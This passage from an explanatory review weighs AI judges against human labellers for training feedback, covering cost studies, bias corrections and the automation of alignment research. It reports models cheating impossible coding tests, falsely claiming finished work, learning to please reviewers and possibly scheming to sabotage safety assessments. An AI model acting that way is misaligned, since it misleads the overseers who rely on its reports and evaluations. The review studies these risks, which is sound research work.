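| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 25.7% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 21.9% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Training with the same small judges but without the annotations made the models worse. Training with the reward model built from human labels reduced leaks, but the resulting models left out necessary information in about 60% of their responses. That reward model was trained on people's preferences and leak labels, but not on their omission labels or written reasons.

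These judges were tiny by current standards. GPT-5.5, which gave a clean response 63% of the time without any of this training, might have been a good enough judge on its own, but Tamber and colleagues report no training run with a judge like it. Even with an extra instruction to protect privacy, GPT-5.5 leaked information in about one scenario in seven.

### Questions on which groups differ

The annotators in the privacy study all spoke fluent English. Tamber and colleagues warn that a single reward hides legitimate disagreement. This matters more when whole groups tend to disagree, because an AI judge then has no single human label to estimate.

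*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) asked 23 freely downloadable models to rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales. It compared their ratings with 43,402 ratings from 971 people who had given their gender, age, race and education. It looked at the spread of each group's ratings because averages can hide disagreement. For example, four men and four women rated a comment about men who make laws about women's bodies. The men all chose the second or third point on the scale, while two of the women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups had the same average, but the women's ratings were more spread out.

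The study measures similarity as

s = 1 − D/4

where D is the average number of steps by which ratings would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's, and 4 is the largest possible distance. In the example D is 1, so s is 0.75.

When not told whose view to take, the models gave ratings closest to those of White, college-educated annotators. Among models trained to follow instructions, similarity to White annotators was on average 0.047 higher than similarity to Black annotators, equivalent to moving just under a fifth of the ratings by one step. The models matched men and women equally well.

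Occhipinti and colleagues tried to remedy this by telling the judge whose opinion to estimate. They added a profile to the prompt, such as the annotator's race and education. The profiles moved the judges' ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. A developer who used them to represent minorities would therefore have done so less accurately than with no profile. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the best current judges, but larger models in the study had the same problem. Each text also had only about six human ratings, so a group's view of any one text is uncertain.

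Human labels can also miss differences between groups if AI wrote all the answers people choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts. The responses differed in whether they reflected traditional or secular values, or whether they stressed security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English answers from 21 models almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

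Suppose someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement and wants an answer that draws on their faith. If the chatbot offers four answers and all are secular, the person's choice among them will not reveal that preference, and collecting more labels will not help. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem with a simple change to the prompt. When they asked one model to write four responses representing diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. The AI widened the range of answers, but people still chose among them in the 233,319 comparisons that the team then collected using this method.

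Supporters of AI feedback can reply that an imperfect estimate can still be useful, as Lee and colleagues found with summaries. Estimates of group opinion may also improve. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method that simulates several different people within each demographic group and combines their answers to forecast the whole population's opinions, without training on opinion data. But only real members of a group can show whether such a forecast is right. A better forecast also can't settle whose opinions should count, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a separate question from what a model should do about disagreement. The argument from preference therefore supports collecting some human labels, but not any particular number. A modest sample may be enough, since statisticians can use it to correct a much larger set of AI labels.

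### When there is no trusted label

Correcting AI labels with a human sample works only if the human labels are right. Bowkis and colleagues consider what happens when they are wrong, and take alignment research as the extreme case. They examine a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the work of making later agents safe. People and the current agents study the next generation and produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developer releases the new agents, which then help to assess their successors.

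The plan could fail if the first agents were scheming and sabotaged the research. Bowkis and colleagues set that possibility aside and argue that even honest agents could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong, because the assessment depends on two tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

One difficulty is deciding what to measure. A developer cannot put a powerful agent in a position to cause a catastrophe and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal workings. Someone then has to judge how well good results on these proxies predict what the agent would do when it could cause real harm. Research on making models more capable has less of this difficulty, because a higher score on a suitable benchmark is usually close to what the researchers wanted.

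The other task is combining evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose a developer starts out thinking that a new agent is equally likely to be scheming or safe. Ten studies then give reassuring results, each twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming are 2¹⁰ to 1, so the chance that the agent is scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the results would have looked reassuring either way. The chance that the agent is scheming is then about 9%, roughly ninety times as high, even though nobody made a mistake in any of the studies. Another ten studies based on the same theory would barely change the figure.

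In practice, nobody knows all the connections. Agents may share weights, training data and a reward model, human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods. A developer could base the assessment on a few important studies, but it would then depend on who chose them.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current forms of assisted evaluation solve the problem. Even when the assessment is broken into parts, some parts still need difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another model. Finding one false step, as in a debate, is also not enough, because a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. They think existing methods have no good way to combine them.

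### Why the errors would be hard to spot

People also make mistakes in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in research by AI agents would be harder to find:

- Training on human approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers miss.
- Agents may make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py and so reveal to the model under test that it is in a test. A reviewer might never think to check the file's name.
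- Copies of the same model may repeat one mistake across many studies, whereas separate research groups are more likely to make different ones.
- Agents can produce far more research than people, which leaves less time to review each study and more possible connections between studies.
- A solution for very advanced AI may depend on concepts that people cannot follow at all.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Wen and colleagues showed the effect of training on approval, at least with small models and hurried judges. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts showed how quickly AI can produce more work than experts can read. Researchers have also measured how often different AI judges make the same mistakes. Mistakes that no person would make and arguments that no person could follow are still mostly predictions.

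Bowkis and colleagues also cite tests with coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. These figures show that models under pressure produce misleading work, but they don't show that a careful reviewer would miss it.

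The paper is an argument about future research, so no experiment confirms it as a whole. It also doesn't show that people working without AI would reach a better assessment in time. Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to first test whether agents can do these tasks reliably, using cases with known answers, but they do not call for an end to automation. They suggest, for example, experiments similar to sandwiching, or having agents redo research finished after their training data ends.

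### Outcomes too dangerous to test

If neither people nor AI judges can tell whether some work is good, a developer might try it out and see what happens. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that this may not be possible for alignment because the most direct feedback is often the most dangerous. For example, giving a new drug to a patient is informative but could kill them, and the safe alternative of testing it on cells in a dish may give results that don't hold for people.

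Developers who want AI to make money could reward it for increasing the value of a simulated investment account, then a real account, then a whole company. Each successive test is closer to the real aim and carries more financial and legal risk, but developers could usually try again after a failure at any stage. Even for a vague task, such as choosing a promising research idea, the results eventually show up in profits or benchmark scores.

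The equivalent final test for alignment would be to release a very powerful system that might be misaligned. If it were, the developer might not get a second attempt. Safer tests exist, but one of the easiest is to check whether research looks good to human reviewers, and that signal fails on tasks that are hard to supervise.

How serious the problem is depends on how well lessons from today's models apply to much more capable ones. If they apply well, developers can release a system, find its faults and correct them before releasing the next one, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But if a later system behaves in ways that no earlier one did, its first serious fault may appear only after release. The note leaves this disagreement unresolved.

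### Judging the work or its source

People often trust work that they cannot fully check because they know something about who produced it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate could try to follow the physics, but they could also look at its authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed it.

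Most judgements combine the two. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. Detail and consistency are good evidence here only because an ordinary person would struggle to invent such a story. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could invent one easily, so the same alibi from it would be very weak evidence.

The distinction helps explain why human review may be weaker for AI research than for human research, even when the two look equally good. A scientist who reviews a colleague's code is looking for honest mistakes, and usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. A reviewer knows less about why an AI agent wrote what it did. The agent may have learned to please reviewers, for example, or to pass the tests by cheating, so the reviewer has to examine its output more thoroughly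 to reach the same confidence.

A developer without trusted labels for a task might still come to trust an AI judge by studying how it behaves on easier problems that people can check, and by looking for evidence of its aims in its reasoning or internal workings. Carlsmith suggests training a model on the easiest level of physics problems and testing it on the next, to estimate how it would do on problems too hard to check. The method fails if the model is scheming, because it could behave well on the problems that people check and differently on the rest.

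Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues because he thinks much alignment research is ordinary empirical science. Researchers can test its claims by experiment, and experiments are much faster on a model than on a brain. He worries most about what he calls conceptual research, which people have to judge before they can run an experiment or check a proof. Examples are philosophy and long-range forecasting, where people have a poor record of reaching agreement.

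Carlsmith would therefore automate the empirical work first and use it to find better ways to judge the conceptual work. For instance, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities can recover those results with the model's help. But he accepts that assembling a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual. The conceptual part includes choosing proxies and combining correlated evidence, so fast progress on experiments would not by itself answer Bowkis and colleagues.

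### A researcher only as good as people

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike replies that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. That model can then work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Alignment researchers could still read and understand what it did, because it would be working at a human level in their own field. Leike thinks such a model is close. He reports that Claude had begun to pass his team's interview on research ideas by early 2025, and wrote almost all of the team's research code by the end of that year.

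This answers the worry about arguments that nobody can follow well, since it postpones such arguments until a trusted AI researcher exists. It is less convincing about the other causes of hidden errors. An agent as capable as a person can still produce more than people can read, repeat the same mistake across a hundred studies, or learn which weaknesses reviewers overlook. Carlsmith also points out that alignment researchers disagree about which existing human work is good, so people who can read a piece of research may still misjudge it.

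Leike adds that many parts of the field have measurable targets. For example, automated audits measure how well a finished model behaves, and automated attacks measure how well safeguards hold. Where no measure exists, researchers could write a rubric, let agents optimise for it, and revise it whenever the agents find a way to cheat. They could also let agents try many ideas, keep the interesting results, and have models replicate those results repeatedly.

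Measurable targets make much of the work easier to automate. Anthropic has tested automated researchers on ten known alignment failures, though *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The targets are also proxies, and someone still has to decide what a good score means. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design the measures themselves. An unnoticed flaw in one measure would then spread to every study that uses it. Having models replicate a result can catch accidental errors, but not a mistake that all the models share.

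Leike plays down the remaining judgement calls, which he says take up very little of his team's research time. A commenter on his post objected that such calls occur throughout the research process and are hard to separate from it. An agent that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which odd results to mention. Each choice may take seconds, but together they can determine what readers of the report believe. Leike concedes that judging which research is worth doing might remain a bottleneck.

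### Whether bad work comes to light

Another reply is that people do not have to judge most work in advance, because they eventually notice if it is bad. A program that cheats its unit tests still fails when customers use it, and a poor marketing plan brings in no customers. Carlsmith adds that companies have strong reasons to improve evaluation, since unreliable work holds back many profitable uses of AI, and that alignment research could borrow the methods they develop.

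This is persuasive for most commercial tasks, where a failure is visible and the company can tolerate it. Physicists correct their mistakes in much the same way, but Bowkis and colleagues observe that correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. They also observe that a field can become less reliable for a time without anyone being able to tell.

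The reply does not cover cases in which the first clear sign of an error is the disaster itself. It also leaves open how long a developer should wait. If a company rewards an agent only after a year of careful checks, it will avoid rewarding work that fails within the year. But it will still reward work whose faults take longer to appear, and training will make the agent more likely to produce such work.

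## What human and AI labels cost, and what they buy

Supporters of AI feedback claim that, on tasks people can judge, it saves labour without making the trained model worse. Lee and colleagues tested this with equal numbers of AI and human labels on the same pairs of answers, and found little difference. A developer with a fixed budget, however, must choose between human labels and about a hundred times as many AI labels for the same money.

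### The same money spent two ways

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared data from people with data from models at equal budgets. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on two tasks, giving helpful replies and summarising Reddit posts. They spent between $100 and $1,000 on each kind of data, and added a budget of $13,000 for human data only.

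The human comparisons came from existing collections. The best one for helpfulness was HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed written guidelines. The summary comparisons were ones OpenAI had collected by 2020. An 8-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic data by taking on a random persona, writing a user's request or a Reddit post, and then writing two answers to it. A 32-billion-parameter judge compared each pair of answers 32 times, in shuffled order, and the majority verdict became the label.

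Banerjee and colleagues estimated the price of human examples from an earlier project, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from a model. That work cost at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 examples, or $1.30 to $1.55 each, and they used the lower figure. For the synthetic data, they counted tokens and applied commercial prices.

| | Human | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summaries |
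|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one labelled pair | $1.30 | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| Price of 10,000 pairs | $13,000 | $102 | $194 |
| Pairs for $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,150 |

Even the synthetic labels cost more than they needed to. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the full helpfulness set, because the judge voted 32 times on every pair. A single vote matched the majority about 92% of the time, and at one vote per pair, 10,000 labels would have cost about $5.

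Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation. Another AI judge then compared each model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the model won.

Helpfulness made most of its gains within the first few hundred dollars spent on synthetic data, then levelled off. Olmo even got worse with more data, as its win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget and the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that extra examples add little new information when they all come from one small model and one judge.

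Human data improved the models much more slowly. A budget of $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons, and models trained on that many HelpSteer3 examples performed about as well as they had before training. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 comparisons, human data overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's win rate reached 59% with $13,000 of human comparisons, and 72% with synthetic ones that cost no more than $1,000. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, with a 41% win rate before any training. Its win rate fell to 20% after 230 human examples, and it needed about 6,000 to recover. After 12,000 examples, which cost $15,600, it reached 53%, still well below its best result with synthetic data.

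At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. But on helpfulness, human data brought two of the three models to a level they had not reached with any amount of the synthetic data. For those models, choosing synthetic data meant a loss in helpfulness, but only compared with spending more than ten times as much on human data. A stronger generator or judge might raise the level synthetic data can reach, since the ones used were far less capable than the best models of 2026.

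### How much the comparison can show

The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated their calculation with human prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per label. Real prices vary much more. An average HelpSteer3 example contains 1,052 tokens, which takes over three minutes to read, so at $12 an hour the reading alone costs about 65 cents. A ten-minute comparison by a specialist who earns $45 an hour costs $7.50. The $1.30 estimate is plausible for general requests but too low for mathematics or medicine.

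No panel of people scored the trained models. Two of the researchers checked the AI judge by labelling 50 of its comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them 72% of the time and with the other 76%. On summaries, the judge agreed with them about as often (78% and 66%), but they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Their kappa was 0.21, so they agreed little more often than they would by chance. With 50 items, any of these percentages could easily be off by 12 points.

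The judge's instructions may also have affected the results for summaries. They prioritized conciseness and clean formatting, and penalized any summary that repeated itself or was longer than the post. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries of 92 tokens on average, compared with 213 for models trained on human data. Many readers like short summaries, so the judge was not necessarily wrong, but other instructions could have produced a smaller gap.

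The comparison is also hard to interpret because the two kinds of data differed in their answers as well as their labels. The human comparisons of summaries date from 2020, while a much later model wrote the synthetic ones. Training began by imitating the preferred answers, so better-written answers would have helped even if the AI judge chose between them no better than a person. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same pairs of answers for both kinds of label, so their result is better evidence about labels. Banerjee and colleagues show what a developer gets from synthetic answers and labels together.

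Human data also varied widely in quality. One popular collection infers preferences from Reddit scores, assuming that higher-scoring comments are more helpful. But Reddit users also upvote jokes, and more people see early comments. All three models did worse after training on this collection than before, even though the researchers had restricted it to serious forums and removed near-ties.

### Cheap labels for a classifier

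*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a simpler job, detecting hate speech. The researchers trained small models to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Six crowdworkers labelled 3,800 training comments for $316, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 for $28. The researchers then tested the classifiers on other comments, each labelled by at least three people.

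The classifiers did about as well with 3,800 AI labels as with 3,800 human labels. With all the AI labels, three of the four classifiers did better than with the human ones. The best rose from 0.726 to 0.771 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The fourth fell from 0.740 to 0.718.

GPT-5.2 did best when it answered the same two questions as the crowdworkers, whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. It then flagged 34% of comments about welfare and jobs as hostile, within a percentage point of the human rate, compared with 62% when it had to give a single overall verdict. The two questions did not help with comments about border control, where it flagged 49 percentage points more than the crowdworkers did.

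The AI labels also made the classifiers more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels were over 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their errors, depending on the classifier, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels. A moderation team that reviews only the uncertain cases would therefore miss more of the mistakes.

This experiment tests classification rather than alignment: the classifiers learned to apply a definition to short comments and wrote no answers of their own, so the study does not cover the risk of reward hacking. It does show how much the price gap depends on the task. A human label cost about 8 cents here, a sixteenth of the price Banerjee and colleagues assumed, because a yes-or-no decision about a short comment takes seconds.

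### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A developer can use cheap AI labels without giving up accuracy by having people label a small sample of the same data. The developer can then measure how far the AI judge departs from the human labels and correct for it across the whole dataset. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to direct preference optimisation.

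In words, the corrected loss is the average loss on all the AI-labelled pairs, minus an estimate of how much the AI labels distort it. In symbols,

L(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π; i, AI) − (1/n) Σⱼ wⱼ · [ ℓ(π; j, AI) − ℓ(π; j, human) ]

Here π is the model in training, and ℓ is its loss on one pair, given either the AI's label or the human's. The first sum covers the N pairs with only an AI label, and the second covers the n pairs with both. The weight wⱼ is 1 if all the answers came from the same model. Otherwise it gives more influence to answers with both labels that resemble those in the larger set.

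When the AI and the person agree about a pair, the bracket is zero. Suppose instead that the AI chose A, the person chose B, and the model in training gives A a 73% chance of being better. As in the earlier example, the model's loss is 0.31 if the label is A and 1.31 if it is B, so the bracket is 0.31 − 1.31 = −1. Subtracting it adds 1 to the total, so training penalises the model for giving the AI's choice the higher probability on that pair.

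The effect on a whole dataset is easier to see with a single quality, such as length. Suppose A is always the longer of two answers, and the AI judge prefers A in 60% of 10,000 pairs. People and the judge both label another 500 pairs, drawn at random from the same source. On these, the judge prefers A 62% of the time and people prefer it 52% of the time. The judge therefore favours longer answers by 10 points more than people do, and the corrected estimate for the 10,000 pairs is

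60% − (62% − 52%) = 50%

The developer could have used the 52% figure from the human labels alone, but 500 labels give a rough estimate. The judge chose the longer answer slightly more often in the sample than in the larger set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a few more pairs where the longer answer was better. The correction adjusts for this difference.

How much it helps depends on how often the judge and people disagree about individual pairs. In the example they must disagree on at least 10% of the sample, because their totals differ by that much, but they could disagree on more if some of the differences cancel out. The standard formula for sampling error shows how many human labels would be as precise on their own as the 500 human labels combined with the AI ones:

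| Pairs on which judge and people disagree | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,220 |
| 20% | about 620 |
| 40% | about 310 |

In the last case, the developer would do better without the AI labels. Xia and colleagues prove a similar result for training. They bound how far the trained model falls short of the best one, and the part of that bound due to the human sample stays the same if the disagreement rate and the number of human labels both fall to a quarter of their original values. A better AI judge therefore reduces the number of human labels needed, but the developer still needs some to find out how good the judge is.

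Xia and colleagues tested the method mostly on simulated errors. They took real human comparisons, reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI judge, and restored the human label for 20% of the pairs. In a more realistic test, a small AI judge supplied most of the labels and a much larger one stood in for people. The two judges agreed on only 62% of pairs. An AI judge determined the win rates in the table.

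| Test | Before training on preferences | Plain mixture of labels | Corrected loss | Accurate labels for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, labels reversed at random | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, labels reversed at random | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small AI judge corrected by a larger one | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

With a fifth of the accurate labels, the corrected loss recovered most of the benefit of having them all. The first two tests provide little evidence about bias, because labels reversed at random don't favour long answers, flattery or anything else. The errors in the third test are more natural, and there the correction closed about 60% of the gap between the plain mixture and fully accurate labels. But no people took part in that test, and the models trained in the summary and dialogue tests had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

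### Why plain mixing failed

Banerjee and colleagues also combined the two sources, spending between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. Synthetic data is so cheap that the 95% split still produced nearly seven synthetic helpfulness examples for every human one, and the 99% split produced about 1.3. The mixtures almost always did worse than the better source alone. For Llama on summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, below both the human result of 59% and the synthetic result of 72%.

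In a plain mixture, each human label counts as one more example. If the developer in the invented case pooled the 500 human labels with the 10,000 AI labels, 59.6% of the labels would favour the longer answer, almost the same share as for the AI labels alone. The correction uses the same human labels to measure the judge's error, which brings the share to 50%.

Banerjee and colleagues could not have made that measurement with their mixtures. People and the AI judge had labelled different answers to different prompts, so any difference could have come from the labeller or from the material. They suggest that mixing diluted whichever source was better.

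The corrected loss might not have improved the results of their mixtures. If the human summaries did badly because the answers in the old dataset were weak, more accurate labels would not have made those answers better. Correction also moves the model towards human preferences, and the AI judge that scored the experiment might not have given higher scores for that.

### Sending only some comparisons to people

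Another way to save labour is to let an AI judge label every comparison and ask people only about those it probably got wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) finds these by training a reward model on the AI's labels, then ranking all the comparisons by how strongly the model's scores support each label. It keeps the labels at the top of the ranking, reverses those at the very bottom, and sends people the doubtful comparisons just above the bottom. It then trains a new reward model on the improved labels and repeats the cycle.

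On two standard datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries, they report matching the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels. Models trained on the resulting labels did better than models trained on all the human labels, perhaps because the process removed some human mistakes.

The method works best when the AI judge's mistakes are irregular. If the judge nearly always prefers longer answers, the reward model learns that preference and agrees strongly with the mistaken labels. Those pairs then end up at the top of the ranking, where the method checks only a few pairs, less than 0.1% of the data (fewer than 100 in 100,000).

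The choice of comparisons also determines whose preferences the model learns. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start with a model that predicts the preferences of many different people, and use three stronger models to estimate where it is wrong. Suppose the first model gives a 90% chance that a certain person prefers answer A. If the stronger models put the chance at 40% on average, the expected squared error is

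0.4 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49

If they also said 90%, the expected error would be 0.09. Comparisons with a large expected error go to people first, and the method can give extra weight to people whose preferences the model predicts poorly or whom the developer considers especially important. With human labels for 20% of comparisons, the method closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels alone. This training experiment used invented profiles with synthetic preferences, so it shows that the arithmetic works but not that the stronger models would spot errors about real people.

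Some systems decide whether to send a question to a person or an AI before either answers it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses a language model as the router. The router is instructed to choose the AI by default, and to choose a person only when a question fits a few narrow patterns on which people without expertise have clearly done better. This minimizes human work, but it depends on knowing those patterns in advance, and they may change with each new model.

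Correction needs a random sample of pairs, while routing picks difficult ones. If a judge is wrong about 5% of all pairs but 40% of the difficult ones, a developer who looked only at the difficult pairs would overestimate its error rate eightfold. A developer with money for 1,000 human labels might therefore use 300 for a random sample and 700 for difficult pairs. Neither use helps if people make the same mistake as the judge. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking existing labels, addresses that case, which routing methods do not deal with directly.

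### Where the human work has gone

AI labels are much cheaper than human ones, but reports from 2026 suggest that AI companies are spending heavily on a different kind of human work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) that these companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what makes a piece of work good. Mercor, which recruits such professionals, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025.

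Automatic checks helped create this demand. Models improved quickly at programming because a computer can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Companies therefore pay people in those fields to write tests. On one Mercor project, several hundred people invented user requests, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed detailed criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

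Writing rubrics can still save labour per judgement. Suppose a writer earns $45 an hour and spends three hours on one rubric, which then costs $135. If an AI judge uses the rubric to score 1,000 answers during training, the human cost is 13.5 cents per answer, about a tenth of the price that Banerjee and colleagues assumed for a comparison. The developer pays for far fewer human hours per score but needs more skilled people, and the total can rise if it wants rubrics for thousands of tasks.

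Many of these workers have lost another job or cannot find one. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, employees with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A woman whom 凤凰网 calls Katya joined Mercor after AI took over much of her content marketing work. Her first project stopped without warning two days after she started, and the company cancelled it a few days later. Her next assignment was an older kind of work, rating conversations between a chatbot and its users.

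Lower-paid workers have even less security. In April 2026 the outsourcing company Sama announced that it would lay off more than 1,000 people in Nairobi who had worked on Meta's AI systems. The workers told Arends (2026, *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*) that the cause was a lost contract rather than automation. They said the company had ended the contract after a Swedish newspaper revealed that Meta's smart glasses were recording intimate scenes. In the United States, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union CWA, describes low wages, unpaid training, and workers waiting for tasks or losing access to them.

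Such accounts show that people lose this work suddenly, but not how many lose it to AI judges. Industry figures don't show this either. Arends cites a Dutch research group that counted almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling, and a forecast that the market will grow from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $10.2 billion in 2034. A growing market could employ fewer people at higher pay, and it may include labelling images and recording speech, which have little to do with judging a language model's answers.

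The best-supported conclusion is that much of the spending has moved from routine comparisons to expert work, especially rubrics and example answers. The evidence is weaker for a similar move into training environments, the simulated workplaces and software projects in which agents practise. Banerjee and colleagues cite several efforts in which models generate these environments, including whole software projects with their own tests.

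## Whether AI judges make the same mistakes as people

Cheap labels from an AI judge help with a task that people cannot reliably judge only if the AI is right where people are wrong. The usual test of an AI judge measures how often it agrees with people, so it cannot show this.

### What agreement with people can show

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) applies the usual test, comparison with human scores, to 54 AI judges. The scores of 36 judges correlated strongly with human scores. In a further check, 27 agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.80 on 1,994 items). *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that well-prompted judges generally reach this level on subjective tasks, which is a good reason to use them where human opinion is the standard.

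On tasks that people misjudge, the same test can rank judges in the wrong order. Suppose people choose the wrong answer in 20 of 100 pairs, and three AI judges label the same pairs:

| AI judge | Right on the 80 pairs people get right | Right on the 20 pairs people get wrong | Accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Makes the same mistakes as people | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
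| Makes partly different mistakes | 70 | 10 | 80% | 80% |

The judge that copies every human mistake ranks first, and the perfect judge ties with one that is wrong a fifth of the time. Xia and colleagues propose using human labels to correct judges on ordinary tasks, but here that would make the perfect judge less accurate.

In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), language models and crowdworkers marked the faulty parts of texts, and the researchers checked samples by hand. The AI annotations they considered correct had only a 24% overlap with the human annotations, so a test of agreement with the human annotations would have counted many of them as mistakes. The researchers considered just 45% of the human annotations correct, about the same as for the models.

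High agreement can also mislead for statistical reasons. In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of business decisions, scores from DeepSeek's V4 Pro correlated better with human evaluators' scores than the evaluators' scores did with one another. The model exaggerated the differences between answers, overrating the best and underrating the worst. This strengthened the correlation even though the scores were less accurate.

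### Biases of AI judges, and the same biases in people

Work from 2023, which Xia and colleagues cite, found that AI judges tend to prefer the first answer they read, longer answers, and answers from models like themselves. The bias towards the first answer has persisted. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges on 1,000 pairs with a known better answer, and all nine leaned towards the first answer although the prompt warned them against it. A developer can easily handle this bias by asking twice with the answers swapped, as Lee and colleagues did, or by shuffling the order so that neither answer benefits consistently.

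The evidence on whether people and AI judges favor longer answers is mixed. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, whether people or OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did the judging. Lee and colleagues, however, found that length seemed to explain much of people's preference for the trained models' summaries. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings conflicted with its direct comparisons about as often as people's did (59.4% of pairs, compared with 58%).

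Favouring related models is a more serious problem, because developers often use a model to judge its own relatives. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI judges marked models' written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its relative Qwen2.5-7B, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right more often (51%, compared with 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. After adjustment for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges.

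An AI judge can favour models similar to itself even without preferring a familiar style. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the answer key for marking others. A wrong answer then counts as right if the judge made the same mistake, and a right answer counts as wrong if the judge got the question wrong. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A real judge also reads the reasoning behind an answer, which might correct its verdict. If it doesn't, training would penalise a model for correct answers to questions its judge gets wrong.

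People have a similar bias. Goel and colleagues cite research in which interviewers favoured candidates with knowledge and traits like their own. A company can put interviewers with different backgrounds on a panel, but an AI judge that labels a million answers applies the same bias to all of them.

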